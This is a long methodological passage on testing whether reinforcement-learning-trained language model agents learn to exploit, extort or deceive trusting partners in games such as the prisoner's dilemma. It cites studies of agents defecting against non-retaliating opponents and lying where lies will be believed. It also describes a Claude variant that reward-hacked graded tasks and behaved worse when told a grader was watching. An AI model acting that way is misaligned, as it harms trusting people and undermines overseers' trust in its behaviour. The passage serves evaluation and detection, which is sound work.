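GPT-5 Nano defects against almost every opponent, so its selectivity would probably be near zero. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are less certain than they look because the frontier models played each game only once against each fixed strategy.

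These rates don't measure selectivity. Tit-for-tat has zero selectivity, but it would cooperate in 100% of the rounds that follow an opponent's cooperation and 0% of those that follow a defection, the largest possible difference. The agent that defects until punished shows the reverse pattern. In its pooled games against AllC and tit-for-tat, it cooperates in 6 of the 16 rounds that follow a cooperation (38%) and in both rounds that follow a defection.

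Affonso finds that Llama 3.3 70B's pattern of cooperating more after defections matches no known strategy, and argues that an opponent could exploit the model by defecting. But an agent that exploits others until they resist would show the same pattern. Only results broken down by opponent can show whether such a model is a likely victim or an exploiter.

Payne and Alloui-Cros come closer to testing this by measuring how often a model returns to cooperation after defecting against a cooperating player. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o-mini did so 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. When the chance was 25%, the figures were 56% and 13%. Gemini was more likely to keep defecting in both cases. However, AllC and tit-for-tat look identical until the round after the first defection, so this measure cannot show whether a model picks out opponents that will never retaliate.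 The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

### Changing the opponent

Selectivity compares separate games. An evaluator can learn more by changing one thing within a game and watching how the agent responds.

Suppose the opponent plays AllC for ten rounds and tit-for-tat from round eleven. The agent that defects until punished defects through round eleven, when the opponent first retaliates, and cooperates from round twelve. AllD keeps defecting, and the coin-flipper still defects about half the time. Switching from tit-for-tat to AllC is less useful, because an agent that has learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat may never discover that its opponent has stopped retaliating. The evaluator should vary the round of the switch and include games without one, since an agent may change its play for another reason, such as the approaching end of the game.

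Another test hides the opponent's history. If the agent sees neither the opponent's moves nor any payoffs that reveal them, it cannot tell AllC from tit-for-tat, so its expected selectivity is zero. A clear difference between the two games would mean information is leaking, perhaps through a running score in the prompt.

The evaluator can then supply a history and change one move in it. In both versions below, the agent defected once, in round two.

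| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Opponent that let it pass | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Opponent that retaliated | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

The opponent's latest move is the same in both histories, so a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in round five either way. An agent that defects more often after the first history is responding to the lack of retaliation. Because the test needs only one decision, the evaluator can sample it hundreds of times with little compute.

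A third kind of change removes the threat of retaliation by giving the agent new partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Most of the language models did not follow this pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. A model that keeps cooperating with shuffled partners may be fair, or it may not have recognized that the change prevents retaliation. Asking it separately whether a partner could retaliate can help distinguish these explanations.

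The last round of a game with a known length is a similar test. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Gemini's drop to zero suggests that it cooperated earlier because defection could be punished.

### Changing the payoffs

If an agent defects for gain, it should stop when defection earns less than cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the evaluator can reduce the lone defector's payoff from 5 points to 2 and keep everything else the same. Against AllC, which always cooperates, cooperation then earns 3 points a round and defection earns 2, so a strategic agent should cooperate.

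The agent that defects until punished fails this test if it is only following a fixed rule, because it keeps defecting against AllC and gets 20 points instead of the 30 it could have had. Its selectivity of 80 points showed that its play depended on the opponent, but not that it was weighing the payoffs.

A trained agent may behave in the same way. After thousands of games in which defection was rewarded, it may have a habit of defecting that a new number in the prompt does not change. This would be evidence against deliberate calculation, but the habit would still harm trusting partners wherever the old payoffs apply.

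The test also needs a control, because models can react to numbers for reasons unrelated to incentives. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best response unchanged, so a purely strategic agent should play as before. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that payoff size explained less of the variation in its results than the combination of model and prompt language, which accounted for 17%. Tests that change the payoffs must therefore keep the language and wording the same.

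Changing the chance of another round changes the incentives even if the payoff table stays the same. Suppose an agent defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating. It gets 5 points now and 0 in the next round, if there is one, instead of 3 in each. Defecting raises its expected score only if the chance of another round is below two thirds.

In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros reduced the chance of another round to 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash then cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7%. Gemini was clearly sensitive to the length of the game, but this is weak evidence that it was responding to an opponent's weakness. The matches averaged only 1.3 rounds, so most moves were opening moves, made before the model knew anything about its opponent.

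### Comparing messages with private information

In games where players talk to each other, the evaluator can check the agent's claims against the rules and what the agent privately knows, as the honesty standard requires. This check depends on knowing what information the agent had when it sent each message, so the log must record it.

As with selectivity, this test compares the agent's behavior with different partners. In Trust-and-Split, one test partner could accept any claim about which hand wins, while another checks claims against the rules and challenges false ones. Suppose an agent holds scissors against rock in 100 games with each partner, and falsely claims to have the winning hand in 60 games with the trusting partner and 20 with the checking one. The 40-point difference suggests that the agent lies more often when its partner will believe the lie.

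Comparing the rates of false claims in the agent's opening messages provides a further check. An agent with no information about its partner cannot adapt its opening message, so it should make false claims there at about the same rate with both partners. The rates should differ only after the partner has accepted or challenged a claim. If they already differ in the opening messages, the cause is chance or leaked information. The same check works for first moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

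### What reasoning traces can add

Many language models write out some reasoning before they move, and this reasoning can suggest what the agent is responding to. If an agent writes that its opponent has never retaliated and then defects, the evaluator knows which fact to change in the next test.

Counting how often traces mention a topic is less informative. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 short rationales and had two language models classify a random tenth of them. Where the two classifiers agreed, 75.3% of the OpenAI models' rationales and 76.6% of Gemini's included reasoning about the opponent's strategy. The percentages were nearly equal even though the models treated their opponents very differently. In addition, one classifier counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's type, while the other counted any reference to the opponent's past moves.

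Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' reasoning contributes to their decisions. For example, in the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the moves whose rationales mentioned the length of the game and in 81.6% of the others. But rationales may mention the end of the game more often when the model was going to defect anyway. In the 75% tournament, one rationale from GPT-4o-mini predicted that the game would probably end, yet the model still cooperated to build trust.

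Word counts have the same weakness. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" through round nine, then switched to words such as "defect" in round ten, when their play also changed. The Claude models that kept cooperating wrote about fairness in their traces. He says this is consistent with these models treating cooperation as a goal in itself, but adds that they may simply not apply backward induction.

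A stronger test is to remove the sentence about the opponent never retaliating from the agent's reasoning and rerun the agent. If its moves don't change, that sentence probably wasn't causing them, at least not on its own.

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention exploitation doesn't show that the agent plays fairly either. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome of the game doesn't directly train the agent to state its real reasons for a move. Two recent training studies show that agents can also learn to exploit others without writing any reasoning.

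### Agents that work out their opponent during a game

Weis and colleagues trained small neural networks with a memory of earlier rounds, not language models. The networks played a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 100 rounds. In each round, each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

The researchers built up the behaviour in stages, with ten training seeds for their main method, which predicts the next 15 rounds before choosing a move:

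1. An agent trained against randomly generated fixed strategies, each defined by five probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent never received a label for its opponent. In tests against specific strategies, it worked out which kind it was facing and moved to a best response within the game.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unequal terms.
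3. Two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating.

The second stage is the clearest evidence of strategic exploitation, because the agent gains by changing what its partner does. The strength of the exploitation depended on the training method. The new agent earned about 0.9 points a round with the main method and about 1.25 with a standard algorithm called A2C, which the researchers ran with five seeds. Mutual cooperation, the fair baseline, would have earned each player 1 point a round, so only the A2C agent would count as an exploiter by that test. The agent trained with the main method fell short of the baseline, even though it earned more than its partner. The two players can never earn more than 2 points between them in a round, so the A2C agent's partner averaged at most about 0.75.

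The A2C result may not carry over to other partners. Weis and colleagues describe the agent's play as irregular and suggest that it found a complex strategy against that particular frozen network. Testing it against frozen agents from other training runs would show how much the strategy depends on one partner's quirks.

In the full experiment, agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Partway through training, the learning agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later. Once they identified a fixed strategy that did not behave like tit-for-tat, they defected heavily against it. Selectivity is meant to detect this kind of difference.

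By the end, the learning agents cooperated with each other. They might still defect against AllC, which always cooperates, because the training rewarded best responses to fixed strategies and the best response to AllC is to defect in every round. An evaluator would have to test their behavior against AllC separately.

Two further versions of the experiment support the explanation that adapting during the game was essential. When the researchers told the agents at the start who they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents ended in mutual defection.

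### Agents that steer another agent's learning

An agent can also exploit a partner by influencing what that partner learns from one game to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. The study was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

One copy was an ordinary learner. It saw the moves from the previous round and updated its policy after every 20-round game, treating its partner as a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, called the shaper, played five games in a row before updating and was trained on its total reward over all five. Its prompt also included a running count of the outcomes across those games. The shaper could therefore learn which moves made its partner more cooperative in later games.

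The payoffs were the usual ones, except that a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. Each condition in the table used five training seeds, apart from the comparison for the last row, which used ten. After training, each pair played 100 games.

| Pair | Payoff per round | Partner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary learner with outcome counts, and ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
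| Shaper and ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| The same, with payoffs shown as a table in the prompt | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| Shaper rewarded with 6 points for mutual cooperation, and ordinary learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the third row are possible only if the shaper defected while its partner cooperated in at least 96% of rounds. The partner could have secured 1 point a round by always defecting, so it did far worse than a victim of extortion, who still gains something by cooperating. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It stayed for a while at a level that kept its partner cooperating, then cooperated even less.

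The shaper seems to have achieved this result by first teaching its partner to cooperate. If the shaper had defected throughout training, its partner should have learned to defect too.

The second row is a control for the shaper's extra information. Outcome counts alone didn't give a learner an advantage, although its counts restarted with each game, while the shaper's carried over. The same control in the game of Chicken shows how easily a chance advantage can look like exploitation. In Chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves. The learner with extra information averaged 2.60 points and its partner 1.38. When the researchers relabeled the partner's moves, which changed how the partner played at the start of training, the learner averaged 1.00 and the partner 3.00.

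In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the payoffs so that exploitation no longer benefits the shaper, and they trained a new shaper for this condition. It steered its partner to mutual cooperation. This shows that the behavior the method produces depends on the payoffs used in training, but not that an agent already trained to exploit would stop when the payoffs change.

In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth of its partner's, and this difference has not been controlled for. Pairing two ordinary learners with the same unequal rates would show how much of the shaper's advantage comes from changing more slowly than its partner.

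Testing only the finished shaper could also miss how it had steered its partner. By the end it defected in nearly every round, so it might have a selectivity close to zero and look like AllD. To detect steering, an evaluator has to pair the agent with a fresh learner, let the learner keep training, and record both players' moves from the first game. The evaluator also has to choose which saved copy of the shaper to test, because one from the end of training may no longer offer the early cooperation that drew its partner in.

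## Separating the effect of training from the base model's behaviour

A trained agent that defects in 70% of rounds against AllC may have learned to do so in training, or the base model may already have defected that often. To find out, an evaluator has to run the base model through the same games with the same opponents, prompts, sampling temperature and program for reading the answers, because changing any of these can shift the defection rate as much as training does.

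### Running both models through the same test

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and the temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the program draws an answer. Suppose both models answer with a single letter, and the base model gives defection a probability of 45% and the trained model 55%. At temperature 1, they defect in 45% and 55% of rounds, a difference of 10 points. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely answer, so the base model never defects and the trained model always does, and the same change in probabilities looks like a difference of 100 points. An evaluator who tested the base model at 0 and the trained model at 1 would get a difference of 55 points. It is safest to test both models at the temperature used in training, and also at the temperature users will get if it is different.

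The choice of prompt causes a similar problem. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, notes that the prompt's format can substantially change the scores of Qwen-Math, a family of mathematics models, before this training. Giving both models the training prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the trained agent has practised on it thousands of times and the base model has never seen it. The evaluator should therefore also test them with a prompt that is new to both.

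The base model also has to be available. Many researchers train only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly. With other methods, researchers have to save a checkpoint before training starts. Companies rarely publish such checkpoints, but the developers of the open model Olmo 3 did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the versions from before and after reinforcement learning to retest a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which had reported a way to detect models that learn to satisfy whatever grades them. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3.

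### How much base models vary

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four social dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times at temperature 0.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated consistently in several of the games however many past rounds it saw. Cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and declined in the other 18.

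An evaluator who showed GPT-OSS-20B two past rounds before training and 80 afterwards could find a drop of more than 70 points that training did not cause.

Published figures can't replace a test of the base model either. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated steadily in *The Memory Curse* but rarely in Affonso's games. The two studies used different opponents and prompts. Liu and colleagues told the models to aim for long-term rewards and said that another round was very likely, usually with a probability of 99%. Both parts of that prompt favour cooperation.

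A single run of the base model may also mislead. With long histories, some cooperation rates varied widely between the three runs of the same setting, with a standard deviation of 24 points for Llama-4-Scout-17B. Liu and colleagues think that one early defection can lead two copies of a model to keep retaliating against each other, so a base model might cooperate often in one run and rarely in the next.

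They also replaced the real history in the prompt with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, and much of the lost cooperation returned. The content of the history therefore affects play, which complicates any comparison of live games. Suppose the base model plays tit-for-tat, and training changes only its first move from cooperation to defection. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the two now take turns defecting. The agent's defection rate over ten rounds rises from 0% to 50%, even though it responds to every past round exactly as it did before.

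To separate the two effects, the evaluator can write a fixed set of histories, show each one to both models, and ask only for the next move. In this example, the models would choose different moves on the empty history and the same move on every other history. Live games are still needed to measure how much the other player loses because of the changed opening.

### The double difference

To measure how much selectivity the training added, the evaluator subtracts the base model's selectivity from the trained agent's. In the formula, each opponent's name stands for the defection rate against it:

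$$\text{added selectivity} = (\text{AllC} - \text{tit-for-tat})_{\text{trained}} - (\text{AllC} - \text{tit-for-tat})_{\text{base}}$$

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. The table applies it to two agents trained from the same base model.

| Model | Defects against AllC | Defects against tit-for-tat | Selectivity | Added selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 28% | 2 points | – |
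| Trained agent A | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 0 points |
| Trained agent B | 70% | 15% | 55 points | 53 points |

Agents A and B look the same when tested only against AllC. Both defect 40 percentage points more often than the base model, and AllC scores 9 points over ten rounds against either of them, compared with 21 against the base model. Agent A defects more than the base model against every opponent, so it may have learned that defection earns more points, or the training may have damaged it. Agent B defects more than the base model against AllC, which never retaliates, but less against the opponent that does retaliate. Damage from training is unlikely to produce that pattern.

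The subtraction can mislead when the rates start near 0% or 100%. Suppose a base model defects 10% of the time against AllC and 5% against tit-for-tat, and training multiplies the odds of defection by nine against both. The odds of defecting against AllC rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a rate of 50%, and those against tit-for-tat rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a rate of 32%. Selectivity rises from 5 points to 18, although training increased the odds by the same factor in both cases. If the base model already defects 95% of the time against AllC, training can raise that rate by at most 5 points.

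Evaluators should therefore publish all four rates along with the double difference. Agent B's two rates moved in opposite directions, which a uniform push towards defection can't explain. An agent whose rates both rose, but by different amounts, needs further analysis. The double difference also combines the noise of four estimates, so measuring it takes more games than measuring any single rate to the same precision.

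### Controls for the training itself

Even a clear double difference shows only that the agent changed during training, not that the reward for points caused the change. During training the agent also practises the answer format, reads thousands of game descriptions and has its weights updated many times, and any of these could explain the change. The evaluator can test these explanations by training extra agents without the reward for points in the game under study, and by changing the test.

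| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune the base model on records of the game, without reinforcement learning | Practice with the format and the rules |
| Train with random rewards | Updates that amplify existing habits, whatever earns the reward |
| Train on another game, with nobody to exploit | Reinforcement learning on games in general |
| Swap the action labels in the test | A learned preference for a letter or word |
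| Reword the prompts in the test | A response to one particular wording |

The last two need no further training, so it makes sense to run them first.

**Fine-tuning only.** If the evaluator fine-tunes a model only on high-scoring games, the model learns to imitate whatever won, including exploitation. Liao, Tomlin and Klein point out that fine-tuning on successful games, as they did in their negotiation experiments, amounts to one round of their main training method. For a cleaner control, the evaluator can fine-tune on a sample of the base model's own games with readable answers, regardless of score.

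**Random or constant rewards.** With GRPO, a constant reward gives every game the same score, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. Any change in the model then comes from other parts of the training procedure. Random rewards do produce updates, but those updates are unrelated to how well the model played.

In mathematics, training on random rewards has sometimes improved a model instead of producing updates that cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, summarises the best-known case, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2025). Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Without the random-reward control, a reader would have credited the whole 29.1-point improvement to rewarding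 correct answers, although nearly three quarters of it was available without any information about correctness.

The gain did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and it mostly vanished on the newer problems of AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* gives three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model, amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The third is that strong models improve under random rewards for reasons other than clipping, whose effect is too weak to explain the gain. The studies used different prompts and settings, and the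 question remains open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test how much a model can improve without feedback on whether its answers are right. When two starting models were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. A random-reward control therefore has to start from the same base model as the agent under study, because a control run on a different model is weak evidence about that agent.

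In a game, random rewards could amplify a habit of cooperating or of defecting. Suppose the base model defects against AllC 30% of the time, the random-reward agent 45%, and the trained agent 70%. Training raised the defection rate by 40 percentage points, but only 25 of those depend on rewarding the agent for game points. If random rewards had instead lowered the rate to 20%, the reward for game points would account for a rise of 50 percentage points.

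For comparison, the same base model can be trained on a different game, such as a coordination game, in which both players earn points only if they choose the same action. If the resulting agent also defects more than the base model against AllC, a player that always cooperates, the original agent's defection needn't come from experience of exploiting anyone.

Training a model on one game can greatly change how it plays others. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B only on written reasoning from the public goods game, choosing passages about long-term results. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate rose in the public goods game and in three games it had not been trained on, by between 14.7 and 79.3 percentage points depending on the game. They chose the passages for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate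 rather than to consider long-term results. Fine-tuning another copy on cooperative moves without that reasoning would help to separate these two explanations.

Swapping the action labels helps show whether an agent learned to defect or only to write a particular letter. Suppose the prompt calls cooperation A and defection B, and the trained agent answers B in 70% of rounds. The evaluator swaps the meanings and runs the test again. An agent that learned to defect will now answer A in about 70% of rounds. An agent that learned to write B will keep writing it, so its defection rate will fall to about 30%. The base model needs the same test because it may already favour one letter.

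Ye and colleagues found that a change of format alone can shift a model's play, so the evaluator should use several wordings of the prompt and calculate the double difference separately for each. If agent B shows 53 points of added selectivity with the training prompt and around 5 with each of three other wordings, it has learned how to respond to one prompt, and the evaluator should not claim that it exploits weak opponents in general.

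### Better skills or better tactics

An agent can also earn more because it has learned to follow the rules. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) studied this in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each player knows only what the items are worth to them. They exchange messages, then each submits a proposal. If the proposals don't match, both players get nothing. A player can score at most 10.

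One study trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, by having it play itself. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games and was then fine-tuned on the records of players who scored above average. In the version of the game where each player kept its own points, the model's mean score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 in games with people.

A sixfold gain in mean score against people does not by itself show that the model learned to take advantage of them, because it could also come from reaching agreement more often. Failed talks score zero, so the mean score is the agreement rate multiplied by the mean score per agreement. The published figures allow a rough calculation of each.

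| | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Games that end in agreement | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Score per agreement | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Agreements that leave no free gains | 32% | 48% | 67% | 64% |

An agreement leaves no free gains if neither player could score more without the other scoring less. The last two rows are derived from rounded numbers, so small differences in them mean little. Even so, the model clearly made far more deals than before and earned about as much per deal. Its deals with people were no more efficient than before.

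The transcripts support this interpretation. Before training, GPT-3.5 often invented items or was inconsistent about their value, and it made formatting errors in 14% of self-play games. After training, it made errors in fewer than 1%. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model got better at following instructions and reaching agreement, and they found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in self-play without this training. Much of GPT-3.5's improvement was therefore in basic competence that a stronger model already had.

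Their experiment also includes something close to the fine-tuning control. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games between people raised its score against people from 0.7 to 4.8, and self-play afterwards raised it to 5.7 at best. Imitation therefore accounts for about four fifths of the total gain.

Self-play scores can't show exploitation in this game, because whatever one copy takes, the other loses. For games with people, the human player's score per agreement is missing. If that score had fallen while the model's rose, the model would have been taking a larger share.

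A more direct way to separate skills from tactics is to split the task between the trained and untrained models. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) did this with agents that answer questions by searching the web. It divided the task into four roles, such as writing search queries and extracting the final answer, and tested all 16 ways of assigning those roles to the trained agent or its untrained version. Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain, but this result may not apply to agents that interact with other players.

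The same method would also work for a negotiation in which one model writes the messages and the other writes the proposals. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| | Base model proposes | Trained model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model writes messages** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| **Trained model writes messages** | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The trained messages add 1.0 point when the base model makes the proposals and 0.8 when the trained model does, an average of 0.9. The trained proposals add 3.0 points with the base model's messages and 2.8 with the trained model's, an average of 2.9. These averages, called Shapley values, sum to the whole gain of 3.8. Most of the gain comes from better proposals, and persuasion or deceit in the messages can explain only a small part. If the messages had accounted for most of the gain, the evaluator would have to read them to tell manipulation from clear communication,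 since either can raise a score.

### Whether the change carries beyond the game

An agent that learns to defect in a game may also become more selfish elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave the trained and untrained models the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say; the Social Value Orientation test, which measures how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's; and a questionnaire on narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the untrained one.

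The dictator game is still a game with payoffs, and a model that has learned to collect points may keep collecting them. The questionnaire is further from the training task, so a shift in the model's answers suggests a broader change. But it measures how the model describes itself, and a model that describes itself as selfish might not act selfishly.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post from August 2026, reports a change in the philosophical opinions of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was a copy of Kimi with the same prompt. Causal decision theory recommends defection here, because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation, because a copy that cooperates has good evidence that its twin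 will too.

The scoring method favoured defection. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. Each answer's score was its average result against the other answers in a group of 16. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and four defect. A cooperator averages (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47 against the other 11 cooperators and four defectors, while a defector averages 24/15 = 1.6 against 12 cooperators and three defectors. The group average is 0.75, so the update makes defection more likely. The same happens with any mix of the two, until all 16 answers defect and score 0.

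After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they can't say how strong it would be in a commercial model's training. The reported results come from one trained model.

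The most useful part of the post for an evaluator is a comparison that nearly produced a wrong finding. One benchmark question mentions that users of LessWrong, an internet forum, mostly favour the choice that evidential theory recommends. Before training, Kimi treated their view as evidence and sided with them. After an early training run, it sided with causal theory and dismissed the users as "amateurs". Comparing the two transcripts suggested that training had made Kimi hostile to the forum.

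The researchers then sampled the untrained model about 1,000 times. It gave the causal answer 11.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% after training, and more than half of those untrained answers contained a hostile remark about LessWrong, such as calling it a "hive mind". Training made the causal answer more common, and hostility tended to accompany that answer. Among answers on the same side, the researchers found no clear effect of training on tone. A striking quotation from a trained agent is therefore weak evidence of what training did until someone has searched for similar ones from the base model.

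Other training has had effects that stayed closer to the trained task. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of Claude in badly designed environments that rewarded cheating. It cheated on many other graded tasks, but on requests that had nothing to do with grading it behaved as well as the ordinary model, unless the prompt said that a grader was watching, in which case it dropped its usual restraint.

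An agent trained on games could similarly behave one way in scored games and another way everywhere else. The evaluator can test for this by giving the trained agent and the base model the same dilemma in two forms. The first prompt lists points and rounds. The second mentions no score and comes from a user who wants help dividing the proceeds of a shared garage sale with a trusting friend. If the trained agent takes more than the base model only in the first form, the change may be confined to games. If it also takes more in the second, the training has changed how it treats people in ordinary tasks.

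### Tracing a change to training pressures

Controls show whether the reward mattered, but not how it made a habit more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The aim is to replace arguments about why a model picked up a bad habit with measurements that others can check.

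A simple equation from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, shows how such an accounting can work. Let *s* be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance of the two:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

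This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait spreads if the answers that have it become more likely, whether or not the trait itself was rewarded.

Suppose an agent defects in 30% of its games. It makes a false claim in half of those games and in a tenth of the others, so false claims appear in 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22% of all games. A training step then raises the share of games with defection to 36% and changes nothing else. False claims now appear in 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 24.4% of games, an increase of 2.4 percentage points, even if no opponent ever believed one. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

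An evaluator who sees more lying after training should check whether the lies earned the agent more points. One way is to take only the games in which the agent defected and compare its points with and without a false claim. If the points are the same, the lying probably increased as a side effect of the agent learning to defect, though the other players are still lied to more often.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied the share of correct hints from 10% to 90%, added a control without hints, and used three seeds for each condition. They measured deference to the user as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested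 a different wrong answer. They then tracked how this difference changed from the start of training, so the result is another double difference.

When half or more of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Training had not rewarded agreement with users itself, but agreeing often led to the right answer. Something similar could happen in a game. If most training opponents resemble AllC, defection earns a high reward so often that the agent may learn to defect against everyone, as agent A did.

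The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. This supports the estimates but can't establish what caused the changes, because the equation holds for any change in the probabilities, whatever its cause. The equation also requires the probabilities that each model gave to the same answers before and after an update, so the developer has to save closely spaced checkpoints during training.

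## How many training runs and episodes a claim needs

Suppose an evaluator trains one agent, tests it in 1,000 episodes and finds that it exploits a cooperative opponent in half of them. That checkpoint's true rate is very likely within about 3 percentage points of 50%. But the result is weak evidence about the training method, because another run with a different seed might produce an agent that rarely exploits anyone. More episodes would only make the estimate for this checkpoint more precise, so a claim about the training method needs more runs.

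*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for models that read images, states that its significance tests "compare specific checkpoints, not seed distributions". The researchers trained most configurations only once, but they trained a second seed for the three most important ones. The pooled data from both seeds covered 21,342 questions and gave a p-value of 0.00027 for their method's advantage, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if these checkpoints were equally good. They still treat two seeds as only an indication of how much runs vary.

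### Runs and episodes in one formula

Let *S* be the number of training runs and *E* the number of test episodes for each. The average over all of them has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S \times E}$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the runs' true exploit rates, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of single episodes within a run. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. More episodes shrink only the second term.

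The table uses standard deviations of 0.2 between runs and 0.5 between episodes. The 0.5 is the largest possible value when each episode is scored as either exploitative or not.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | Unknown |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.12 | ±50 points |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.08 | ±19 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.07 | ±17 points |
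| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.05 | ±11 points |

Eight runs of 20 episodes each give an estimate more than twice as precise as one run of 1,000 episodes, with about a sixth as many episodes in total. Increasing each of the eight runs from 20 to 1,000 episodes narrows the interval by only 2 points.

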